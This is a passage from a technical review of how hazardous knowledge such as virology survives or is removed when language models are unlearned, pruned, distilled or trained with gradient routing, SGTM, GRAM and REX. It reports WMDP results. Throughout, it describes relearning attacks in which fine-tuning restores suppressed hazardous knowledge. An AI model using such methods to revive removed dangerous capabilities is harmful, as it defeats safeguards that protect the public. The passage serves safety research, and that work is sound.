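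Some of that gain surely comes from shared style and formatting. If shared subject matter contributes too, harmless virology papers could maintain the general knowledge that a hazardous paper relies on, such as vocabulary and standard methods. It is less clear that they would maintain a specific result that appears only in the removed papers. A good test would retrain identical child models on two filtered sets, one with ordinary biology and one with no biology, and compare how much hazardous knowledge each model kept.

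### Changing the filter partway through training

A simpler test would leave out pruning and switch on a filter partway through a training run. Two of the four filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had their filter changed between main pretraining and the final phase. One went from the strict terms-only filter to the looser one with a classifier, and the other did the reverse.

If early exposure left a lasting trace, models with the looser filter in main pretraining should score higher on hazardous questions than models with the strict one, when both had the same filter in the final phase. They scored higher on the stricter multiple-choice questions, by 1.4 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other, but with 868 questions, chance variation in each score is about 1.6 points. On the cloze questions, they scored 0.8 points higher in one pair and 1.0 point lower in the other. These differences are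 too small and inconsistent to show whether early exposure left a trace.

A large effect was unlikely in any case. The looser filter added only documents that the classifier had judged harmless, so none of the four models trained on most of the hazardous text before it was filtered out. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies the timing of safety measures within a 600-billion-token run, but its models trained on safe text before the measures began, so it can't show whether a late filter removes what a model has already learned.

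A direct test would be to take the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint from the end of main pretraining and train it on the filtered final-phase data. This would take 11,921 steps, about an eighth of the 100,000 in the weight-decay example. Nearly a quarter of the final-phase text in the unfiltered run came from a collection of scientific papers, so even after filtering the model would probably train on a lot of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues have already trained the two models needed for comparison, one unfiltered throughout and one filtered throughout. If the retrained model scored close to the unfiltered one, that would mean the 50 billion filtered tokens had erased little. A score close to the filtered model's would be harder to interpret, because the new training might have suppressed the answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

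## Why matching outputs does not show that knowledge is gone

A model can stop giving answers on a subject and still relearn it far faster than a model that never knew it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by starting two models from different weights and training them to produce nearly the same outputs. Their experiment involves no pruning, but it isolates the effect of inherited weights better than any other published result.

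Researchers first trained a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. They trained another model of the same shape on a billion tokens of English alone. They called it the oracle because it behaves as the bilingual model would if someone had removed its Korean perfectly. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on a mixture of English and Korean text, using the forward KL divergence. One student started with all the bilingual model's weights, and the other started with random weights.

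The divergence fell close to zero for both students, so the bilingual model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never trained on it. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean text in the bilingual model's original training. They repeated the run at ten learning rates and, at each checkpoint, recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved. The student with inherited weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student with random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, and this gap appeared at every learning rate.

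In an arithmetic version of the experiment, the models had 300 million parameters and trained on English text mixed with equations and word problems. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The relearning test again lasted 500 steps, which here was about 2 million tokens. The student with inherited weights recovered the removed skills much faster than the other student or the oracle.

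The training loss helps explain this because KL divergence depends only on outputs. Once a student's outputs match the oracle's, the loss is close to zero and training hardly changes the weights. Anything in the weights that doesn't affect the outputs can stay there. The student that started with random weights had no hidden knowledge of Korean to retain.

The bilingual student resembles an unpruned child model retrained with a better teacher than the usual unfiltered parent. The matching also covered the full pretraining data once, a far larger share than Minitron retraining uses.

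The result may not apply directly to hazardous knowledge, for two reasons. First, Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, a far larger share than virology has in any parent model's. Second, the students kept processing Korean text while they learned to match the oracle, which may have helped preserve the weights that handle Korean. Luo and colleagues retrained a bilingual model on text without French, and it lost most of its advantage in relearning French. A child model retrained on filtered text is closer to that case.

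### Distilling into random weights

A developer who had an oracle would not need unlearning, because an oracle is already a model trained on perfectly filtered data. So Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model. They tried three methods:

- GradDiff raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on wanted text.
- MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all possible tokens when it reads unwanted text.
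- RMU pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction.

These methods act quickly. In 100 steps, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 32 to about 1 in 240,000. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic version, 10 steps of MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. But the unlearned models soon relearned what they had lost.

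Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized model of the same shape, using the original pretraining data and number of steps. The new models relearned much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases, they were about as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

The student does so well because it can learn only from the teacher's outputs. On Korean text, the MaxEnt teacher gives almost every token the same probability, so its outputs contain very little information about Korean. Knowledge that survives in the teacher's weights doesn't reach the student unless it affects those outputs.

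The method therefore depends on how completely the teacher's outputs hide its knowledge. If the teacher still gives the right answer a slightly higher probability than wrong ones, the student learns that preference with each training example. In the arithmetic version, the RMU teacher still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 62%. Its student was less resistant to relearning than the other students, though more resistant than the RMU teacher itself.

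This approach needs far less labelling than filtering. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation used unlabelled text. However, the developer has to repeat all of pretraining, which pruning is meant to avoid.

### UNDO, a start between old and random weights

To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues tried starting the student partway between the teacher's weights and random ones. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They unlearn the subject, damage a copy of the resulting model, and then distil the undamaged version into the damaged copy. The student's starting weights are:

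θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights of the kind used to start a new model. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. The student starts with the teacher's weights when α = 0 and from random initialization when α = 1 and β = 1.

In most of the tests, β was 0.1, so the damage mainly shrank the weights. At α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. A weight of 0.050 paired with a random value of 0.020 becomes 0.4 × 0.050 + 0.06 × 0.020, or 0.0212.

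The researchers distilled each damaged copy until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted subject or had passed once through the pretraining data. They measured robustness on a scale between two reference models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Robustness is calculated from P, the performance on the removed subject after a relearning attack. Suppose an attack brings the unlearned model to 80% accuracy on multiplication, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 62%. The robustness is then (62 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 0.6. A score of 0 means UNDO added no robustness to the unlearned model, and a score of 1 means it did as well as filtering.

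UNDO was tested with 11 values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Robustness rose with α, and so did the number of distillation steps the student needed. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, the improvement became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. Changing β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

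*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method that repeatedly mixes the current weights with random ones. If each round replaces 10% of the current values and nothing restores them between rounds, about 12% of the original weights remain after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰). After enough rounds, the weights become statistically similar to those of a newly initialized model.

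The amount of retraining needed is a problem for a developer who wants to shrink a parent model. At α = 0.6, recovery took text equal to about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. A developer who damaged a child that much, and needed the same share of the parent's 8 trillion tokens to repair it, would lose most of the savings from pruning. The share may be smaller for large models, but Lee and colleagues lacked the resources to test this.

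### The WMDP test on Gemma

They did run a smaller test with a released model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. After unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU, they shrank every weight by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0) and distilled the model on 300 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia and educational web pages, with some artificial conversations.

The researchers attacked the resulting models in seven ways, varying the learning rate each time. Some attacks used hazardous papers and others used questions and answers drawn from them. UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods and both subjects, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods reached a similar balance between general ability and resistance, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had in the Korean and arithmetic tests.

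Lee and colleagues put this down to too little retraining. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, so 300 million is only 0.015% of its pretraining, and a round of Minitron retraining is more than 300 times as long. They couldn't use stronger damage, because the model no longer recovered:

| α | MMLU after retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
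| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting used to compare methods on the smaller models, Gemma did no better than guessing. The test does show that damage followed by distillation can make hazardous knowledge harder to recover in an ordinary pretrained model. But the teacher had already unlearned the subject, so the student did not relearn it from the teacher's outputs. A developer who prunes an unfiltered parent and uses that parent as the teacher skips the unlearning step.

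### Why knowledge returns after unrelated training

Lee and colleagues attacked their models by training them on text about the removed subject. A child model is retrained on filtered text, so it matters more whether training on other subjects can revive hidden knowledge. The experiments with harmless text showed that it sometimes can.

The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition, where researchers can retrain a small model without the unwanted examples and compare. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn a set of unusual pictures of airplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, the same as for a model that had never trained on them. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the remaining pictures. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100%. The model that had never trained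 on the removed pictures stayed at 50%, so the unlearned models could not have learned the answers from the remaining pictures.

Researchers had noticed something similar decades earlier, and Harvey and Stone (1995) explained it with geometry in *Unicycling Helps Your French*. They treat a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, where A is the point at which the network performs a task perfectly. Random damage moves the weights to a point B some distance away. New training on an unrelated task then moves them from B toward a distant point C. The path first comes closer to A unless B lies on the small part of the sphere around A that faces C. In a space with many dimensions, that part covers almost none of the sphere, so performance on the old task should nearly always improve for a while.

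In the experiments, the effect was weaker. After random damage, one pass through the unrelated data improved performance on the old task in 65.3% of 380 runs, and more than half still showed an improvement after 50 passes. When the network had instead forgotten the task by learning something else, the improvement disappeared in most runs after about five passes.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, found that the weights do more than drift closer by chance. They trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each requiring a certain group of inputs to be true. In networks this small, researchers can see in the weights how each clause is stored. The team used three methods to remove one clause. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the clause. The task-vector method fine-tunes a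 copy on the clause and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student from the original network using only data on the other clauses.

They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 passes through the data. The table gives the share of runs in which a network again recognised the removed clause at least 80% of the time, and the median number of passes this took.

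| Method of removal | Fine-tuned on other clauses only | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on the removed clause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% (37 passes) | 100% (9) | 100% (7) |
| Task vector | 83% (14 passes) | 100% (10) | 100% (10) |
| Distillation into a student | 0% | 0% | 100% (17) |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged. Kodama and colleagues compared the weight changes and found that fine-tuning moved the weights back along nearly the same line that removal had moved them, whereas random drift would have spread in many directions. They suggest that the clauses share features, so training on one clause restores features that another needs.

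The student's weights were unlike the original network's, and training on other clauses never restored the removed clause. This is similar to a developer distilling an unfiltered teacher into random weights using filtered text. However, the networks are tiny, and the clauses in these runs shared no inputs. Harmless and hazardous biology overlap far more, so a teacher's outputs on harmless text could reveal more about the removed subject.

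Large language models have too many weights for anyone to trace a fact in this way, but 2026 studies offer some clues about what makes unlearned knowledge return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After a model had unlearned ten of these authors, the researchers fine-tuned it and tested whether it could name them again. Training on identically worded questions about other authors brought the names back more readily than training on other facts about the same ten.

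The study also re-examined BLUR, where training on text about related subjects had seemed to restore more knowledge than training on unrelated text. The related sets were larger, so models had trained on them for more steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, training on meaningless Latin filler text restored the answers about as well as training on text about the character.

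Earlier work on where models store facts may explain why such different texts have the same effect. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), that work suggests that fine-tuning-based unlearning leaves facts in the model but blocks a retrieval route that many of them share. The study scored how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was inside each unlearned model. Two versions of the score had correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 with how much knowledge a model recovered overall, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. This would be expected if repairing the shared route restored access to many facts together.

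Unlearning that harms a model's general ability seems especially easy to reverse. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) tracked 50 unlearning runs and found that fine-tuning could usually reverse any forgetting that occurred after unlearning had raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 0.1%. Forgetting that occurred before that point lasted. Later training probably repairs the general damage and undoes the forgetting that came with it.

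Pruning causes much more general damage than unlearning does, and retraining repairs much of it. If hazardous facts survive pruning but the pruned model loses the general ability to retrieve them, retraining on filtered text could restore that ability and bring back some of the answers. The analogy with unlearning is limited, because unlearning usually leaves the old weights almost unchanged, while pruning permanently deletes many of them.

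### Whether pruning acts like noise

Like an UNDO student, a pruned child starts with damaged weights and then learns to match the outputs of an undamaged model. But UNDO's α measures how far every weight moves toward a random initialization, while pruning deletes some weights and leaves the others as they were. We therefore can't assume that a child with half its parameters removed has lost about as much hidden knowledge as an UNDO model with α = 0.5.

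Pruning could well erase more than UNDO does. UNDO's shrinking of the weights destroys no information by itself, since anyone who knew α could divide the weights by 1 − α and recover the old model. The erasing must happen during the distillation that follows, when the damaged network makes large errors and its weights have to change a lot to correct them. A freshly pruned network also makes large errors, and nobody can recover its deleted weights by rescaling the remaining ones.

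Pruning may also single out the right weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the text activates its input. In a layer that computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ, the gradient for each weight is:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ

If xⱼ is zero on all the retraining text, the gradient is zero too. Pruning that scores weights by average activity tends to remove those that respond only to hazardous virology. If pruning only sets such a weight to zero, retraining on filtered text produces no gradient to rebuild it. If the developer has removed the whole neuron, there is no weight left to rebuild.

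The researchers tested deliberate removal by deleting weights that mattered much more for unwanted text than for other text. They used Qwen2.5 14B and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, on which the original model scored 58.3%. RMU, an unlearning method, lowered the score to 47.9%, but fine-tuning on harmless text brought it back to 55.2%. The pruned model scored 42.9%, and 41.7% after the same fine-tuning. Pruning also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%, so it removed much more than hazardous knowledge. An attacker with hazardous text could reactivate the inputs, which weakens the protection.

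If a hazardous weight survives pruning, retraining on filtered text changes it only through weight decay, because the text doesn't activate it and so gives it no gradient. Pruning also tends to keep the weights that hazardous knowledge shares with ordinary subjects, and the child inherits them at full strength. UNDO with α = 0.6 instead shrinks every weight by 60%, however useful it was to the parent.

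Pruning damage can be measured by how far the weights move, as a share of their original distance from zero. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, deleting the smallest half moves them only 27% of that distance, about as far as UNDO with α = 0.25. Deleting a random half moves them 71%. Pruning by size therefore leaves a model much closer to its parent than random pruning does, though both delete half the weights.

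Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image models resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved from the original. On that evidence, choosing the least important weights to delete should preserve more hidden knowledge than deleting weights at random. But distance is a poor guide for language models. Across 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.36 between distance and the amount of content that came back. Their own measure had a correlation of −0.78. It scores each weight by its importance for unwanted text, Fᵢⱼ, and for wanted text, Rᵢⱼ. It then compares both with the squared changes in the weights, D:

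FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The score is high when the changes fall on weights that mattered for the unwanted text and spare those that mattered for everything else. A developer who prunes for general ability deliberately spares the weights that matter for everything else. How much the pruning affects the weights that matter for the unwanted text depends on how much hazardous knowledge shares its weights with other abilities, and nobody knows what proportion is shared.

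Older mathematical work suggests that the type of damage matters as well as the amount. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) studied linear networks that learn two sets of associations, then partly forget both when random noise is added to the weights. They proved that relearning one set is likely to improve the other, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. In their standard case, the expected gain per association is n₂/n, where n₂ is the number of associations relearned and n is the number of weights. Relearning 90 associations gives a gain of 0.90 in a network with 100 weights, but only 0.09 in one with 1,000. Pruning redundant weights would therefore increase the recovery of associations that were not relearned.

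The effect reverses when the weights shrink toward zero instead. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that relearning one set then makes the other worse on average, by an amount that grows with the square of the shrinkage. This may be one reason UNDO works without noise, although real language models aren't linear.

Pruning falls between these two cases. Deleting a random half of the weights is the same as halving every weight and then randomly adding or subtracting half of its original value, which gives either the full weight or zero. The halving should make hidden knowledge less likely to return, and the random change should make it more likely. The theorems don't establish which effect would be stronger in a real child model, and developers don't choose which weights to prune at random.

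No published experiment appears to have compared pruning, shrinking and noise on copies of the same model, with the same filtered retraining and relearning attack afterward. The copies would also need to end up with similar general ability, because a badly damaged copy could regain little and so appear safe. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack raised the WMDP accuracy of two unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that still worked well by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions regained little, but only because their general abilities had already collapsed.

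Until someone runs that comparison, it is safer to assume that a child keeps more knowledge than its pruning ratio suggests. Developers prune in ways that let the child recover with little training. In the UNDO experiments, the students that recovered with the least training also relearned the removed subject fastest.

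## Removing hazardous knowledge before or during the cut

Pruning deletes weights anyway, so a developer could try to delete the ones that hold hazardous knowledge. But many of those weights also hold knowledge of harmless subjects such as vaccines and cell biology, so deleting them removes some of that knowledge too. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tried this for cybersecurity, the model's MMLU score fell by 12 points.

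Even when knowledge sits in one set of weights, current unlearning methods rarely find it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split 1,200 profiles into six groups and let each group's text update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. They then used several unlearning methods to remove details from three of the groups and checked whether each method had changed the right weights. A method's score is the probability that a weight holding the details shows more sign of unlearning than a weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515.

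A simple method given the location in advance scored 0.915. Models treated with it also leaked the fewest email addresses after the researchers fine-tuned them on other people's details and questioned them again. For phone and licence numbers, though, the best ordinary method did equally well. Boglioni and colleagues concede that knowledge in real models may not be so localized, in which case there would be no small set of weights for any method to find.

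### Confining a subject during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can decide where the knowledge goes before the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way of doing this in *Gradient Routing*. Training works backward from the loss, using gradients to find how much each part of the network contributed to the error. Gradient routing multiplies each step of that backward calculation by a number α, which can differ between training examples:

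gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v, u) · (gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is one part of the network, and the sum runs over the parts u that take its output as input. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, no correction from the example passes back through it, though the model still uses the connection to make its prediction. The developer reserves a small region of the network, keeps corrections from hazardous text out of the other regions, and deletes the reserved region after training.

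The researchers tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology papers by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two of the hazardous documents. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on hazardous papers and 0.03 above it on web text. This difference is real, but training on only two documents is a weak attack.

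Routing a few words can also affect where a model represents related ones. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one position in a model's internal list of numbers, tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. They call this absorption. Once a region has features that help with a subject, the model uses them for similar unlabelled text and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Data filtering lacks this protection, because a model learns from a document the filter misses as it would from any other.

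Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their version, selective gradient masking, or SGTM, computes the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero just before the weights change. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
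| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The developer switches off the reserved weights while training the model on other subjects, so that it learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, the unwanted subject. After deleting these, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology and measured how much biology text it needed to match an unfiltered model. It needed 92 million tokens, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million.

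SGTM made training on general subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient, but it tolerated mistakes in the labels. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. That share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Even the Wikipedia model was too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so Shilov and colleagues measured only loss.

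### GRAM and removable modules

A developer may also want to keep the hazardous knowledge for some users, such as vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed GRAM for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds several small networks to the feed-forward block in each layer, one for each restricted subject. The block's output is

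h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core network, each other Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The labels on the training text determine which parts learn:

- On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module joins in and learns too, which accustoms the core to working with or without modules.
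- On text about a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always learns, while the core and the other shared weights, including attention, learn only with probability p_as.

In the main experiment, p_as was 0.5, so the shared weights still learned from about half the virology batches, and GRAM didn't completely confine virology knowledge to the module. A higher p_as makes the full model better at the restricted subject, but leaves more knowledge of it in the model after the developer removes the module.

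Even so, the results came close to those of data filtering. The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM run could replace five separately filtered models, one trained on none of these subjects and four trained on one each, with a fifth of the training compute. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed the subjects much better than filtering did. Without its modules, the GRAM model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

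GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more of the unwanted subjects in larger models. However, Roland and colleagues used a light attack, fine-tuning each model on only about 500,000 tokens of the removed subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues also left open how instruction training would affect the separation.

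A developer who plans to make small models could use gradient routing, SGTM or GRAM to produce a cleaner parent. The developer trains the parent once, keeps the full version for trusted users, and deletes the part reserved for hazardous knowledge from a copy before pruning it. The deleted part is small, so ordinary pruning must still do nearly all the shrinking. Nobody appears to have pruned such a parent, and none of these methods helps with a model that has already finished pretraining.

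### REX, step by step

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method meant to gather hazardous knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model after the model has learned it. The clearest example is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 40 layers of 256 experts each. For each token, the router picks eight experts in each layer.

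They start by counting how often the router picks each expert i on hazardous text and on general text, and take the difference:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

Suppose the router picks one expert for 10% of hazardous tokens and 9% of general ones, and a second expert for 4% of hazardous tokens and 0.5% of general ones. The first scores 0.01 (0.10 − 0.09) and the second 0.035 (0.04 − 0.005), so the second ranks higher even though the router picks it for fewer hazardous tokens. In each layer, the researchers copy the eight highest-scoring experts and the router weights that select them. They also scale down the originals to weaken their hazardous knowledge, by half in the biology experiment on Qwen. Setting the originals to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability.

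The model is then trained on about 164 million tokens of hazardous biology and 109 million tokens of general text, with an update rule similar to SGTM's. Hazardous text updates only the copies, general text updates only the original experts, and both update the router. On general text, the copies' router scores are set to minus infinity so that the router can't select them. The originals' hazardous knowledge should fade because training doesn't reinforce it.

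Two extra losses teach the router to keep the traffic apart. One applies a penalty when the copies receive less than 75% of the routing weight on hazardous text, or more than 2% on general text. The other keeps the copies out of the router's top eight on general text:

L_rank = max(0, δ − (s₈ − h_max))

Here s₈ is the eighth-highest router score among the original experts, h_max is the highest score among the copies, and δ is a margin of 0.1. If s₈ is 2.00 and h_max is 1.95, the gap is 0.05, which is 0.05 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.05.

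In four of the six experiments, including both on Qwen, the researchers set the copies' learning rate to zero, so the copies learned nothing new from hazardous text. The router learned to send hazardous tokens to them, and the original experts changed. At least on Qwen, then, REX depends less on writing knowledge into new experts than on making the original ones dispensable.

The researchers then delete the copies and apply RMU to the feed-forward weights of a few early layers to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge. The table shows Qwen at each stage of the process.

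| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After training, with the copies | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Same model with the copies put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies attached, then copies deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuned after the copies were deleted | 63.0% | 79.4% |

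Jin, Ma and colleagues report that deletion lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points, which is the difference between the cleaned model's score with its copies (80.8%) and without them (32.4%). This gap shows that the copies can supply almost all the missing answers. Deletion alone, before the RMU step, lowered the score by only 18.9 points. The model still had about 65% of the original's score after subtracting 25 points from each for guessing.

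The loss of hazardous knowledge depended on which experts were deleted. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to an average of 78.9%. MMLU ended at about 82% in both cases. A developer who prunes a few experts from each layer without regard to subject should therefore not expect to remove hazardous biology knowledge.

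The cleaning also removed some harmless biology knowledge. Accuracy on the ten MMLU subjects closest to biology and health fell from 86.9% in the original Qwen to 66.9% in the cleaned version, while accuracy on everything else fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

### What stays in the shared weights

While REX gathers the knowledge, it freezes the attention heads, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, the output layer, and any feed-forward block that processes every token. Deletion leaves in place whatever these parts contribute to hazardous answers. The original experts may also retain some of the knowledge. The 62.9% score shows that a lot remains, but not how much is in the frozen parts and how much is in the original experts.

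The fine-tuning results suggest that RMU hides this remainder more than it erases it. Jin, Ma and colleagues trained each model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, leaving out the life-science material. Qwen with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on WMDP-Bio. The REX version rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, but the researchers had reattached the copies for the fine-tuning and deleted them again at the end. When they fine-tuned it without the copies, it reached 63.0%, almost exactly its score before RMU. Intern-S2's score fell from 64.3% to 29.6% with RMU and returned to 64.6% after the same fine-tuning. Gemma 4's score recovered only partly, from 33.6% to 55.7%, compared with 70.2% before RMU.

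Deletion therefore has a lasting benefit, since 63.0% is well below the 78.8% that Qwen reached after the same RMU treatment and fine-tuning without deletion. But the lower figure of 42.8% depends on having the copies during fine-tuning. Jin, Ma and colleagues explain this figure by saying that hazardous updates go into the copies and are removed with them. It may also be that the copies already produced the answers, so training did little to undo the suppression in the other weights. In that case the knowledge would still be there. Someone who downloads the released model has no copies to reattach, so further fine-tuning could raise the score toward 63%.

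The same problem affects a developer who wants a smaller model. REX adds eight experts per layer and removes eight, so Qwen ends at its original size and the developer still has to prune it. One Minitron round of retraining uses nearly 400 times as many tokens as this fine-tuning test. If the developer deletes the copies before pruning, that much retraining could revive the remaining knowledge. It might be safer to delete the copies after pruning and retraining, but the pruning method would have to spare them, and nobody seems to have tried this.

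### Unlearning and pruning together

Pruning and unlearning can also share one procedure. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026) did this for image models in *PruneForget*, using the data they wanted to remove to help choose which weights to prune. For each group of weights, they compute a sensitivity score:

S = √( G_u² / (G_r² + ε) )

G_u is the size of the gradient on the unwanted images, for a loss that pushes the model to give every answer the same probability. G_r is the size of the ordinary training gradient on the images to keep, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the group matters more for the unwanted images than for the images to keep.

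The method divides each group's usual importance score by its sensitivity. If two groups each have an importance of 10 but sensitivities of 4 and 0.5, their new scores are 2.5 and 20, so the method first prunes the group tied to the unwanted images. Before pruning, it also shrinks sensitive weights toward zero. Afterward, it fine-tunes the smaller model to do well on the remaining images and badly on the unwanted ones.

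Tai and colleagues compared the result with an ideal model, retrained without the unwanted images and then pruned. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from that model, in percentage points, when half the training images were unwanted. Pruning removed half the channels in each layer of the CIFAR-10 models and a fifth in the TinyImageNet models.

| Procedure | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
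|---|---|---|
| Prune only | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Prune, then unlearn | 3.19 | 3.51 |
| Unlearn, then prune | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| PruneForget | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The joint method came closest to the ideal, but the order of the separate steps mattered more. Unlearning after pruning did much worse than unlearning before it. On CIFAR-10, unlearning after pruning lowered accuracy on new images by more than three points, probably because it damaged a small network that got no further training to recover.

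These results don't transfer easily to hazardous knowledge. The unwanted images were a random half of the training set, and the ideal model, which never trained on them, still classified 92.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.9% for a model that had only been pruned. A model that has never seen hazardous virology would do far worse on it than one that has. A pruned model that matches the ideal model's accuracy might also still relearn the images faster. Tai and colleagues describe LLM-Eraser, a method for language models that also uses the unwanted data to choose what to prune. It did badly in their tests, but they tested it on images, which it was not designed for.

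### Four options for a developer

A developer who wants a small model without hazardous knowledge can filter the parent's training data, unlearn the parent before pruning, gather the knowledge and delete it, or give the small model random starting weights.

| Option | Main cost | Robustness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune a filtered parent | Training a new parent, if the existing one is unfiltered | Probably high, apart from what the filter missed | Relearning tests on filtered models that nobody had pruned |
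| Unlearn the parent, then prune | A short training run | Low for common methods | Many tests on unpruned language models; the order of steps tested on image models |
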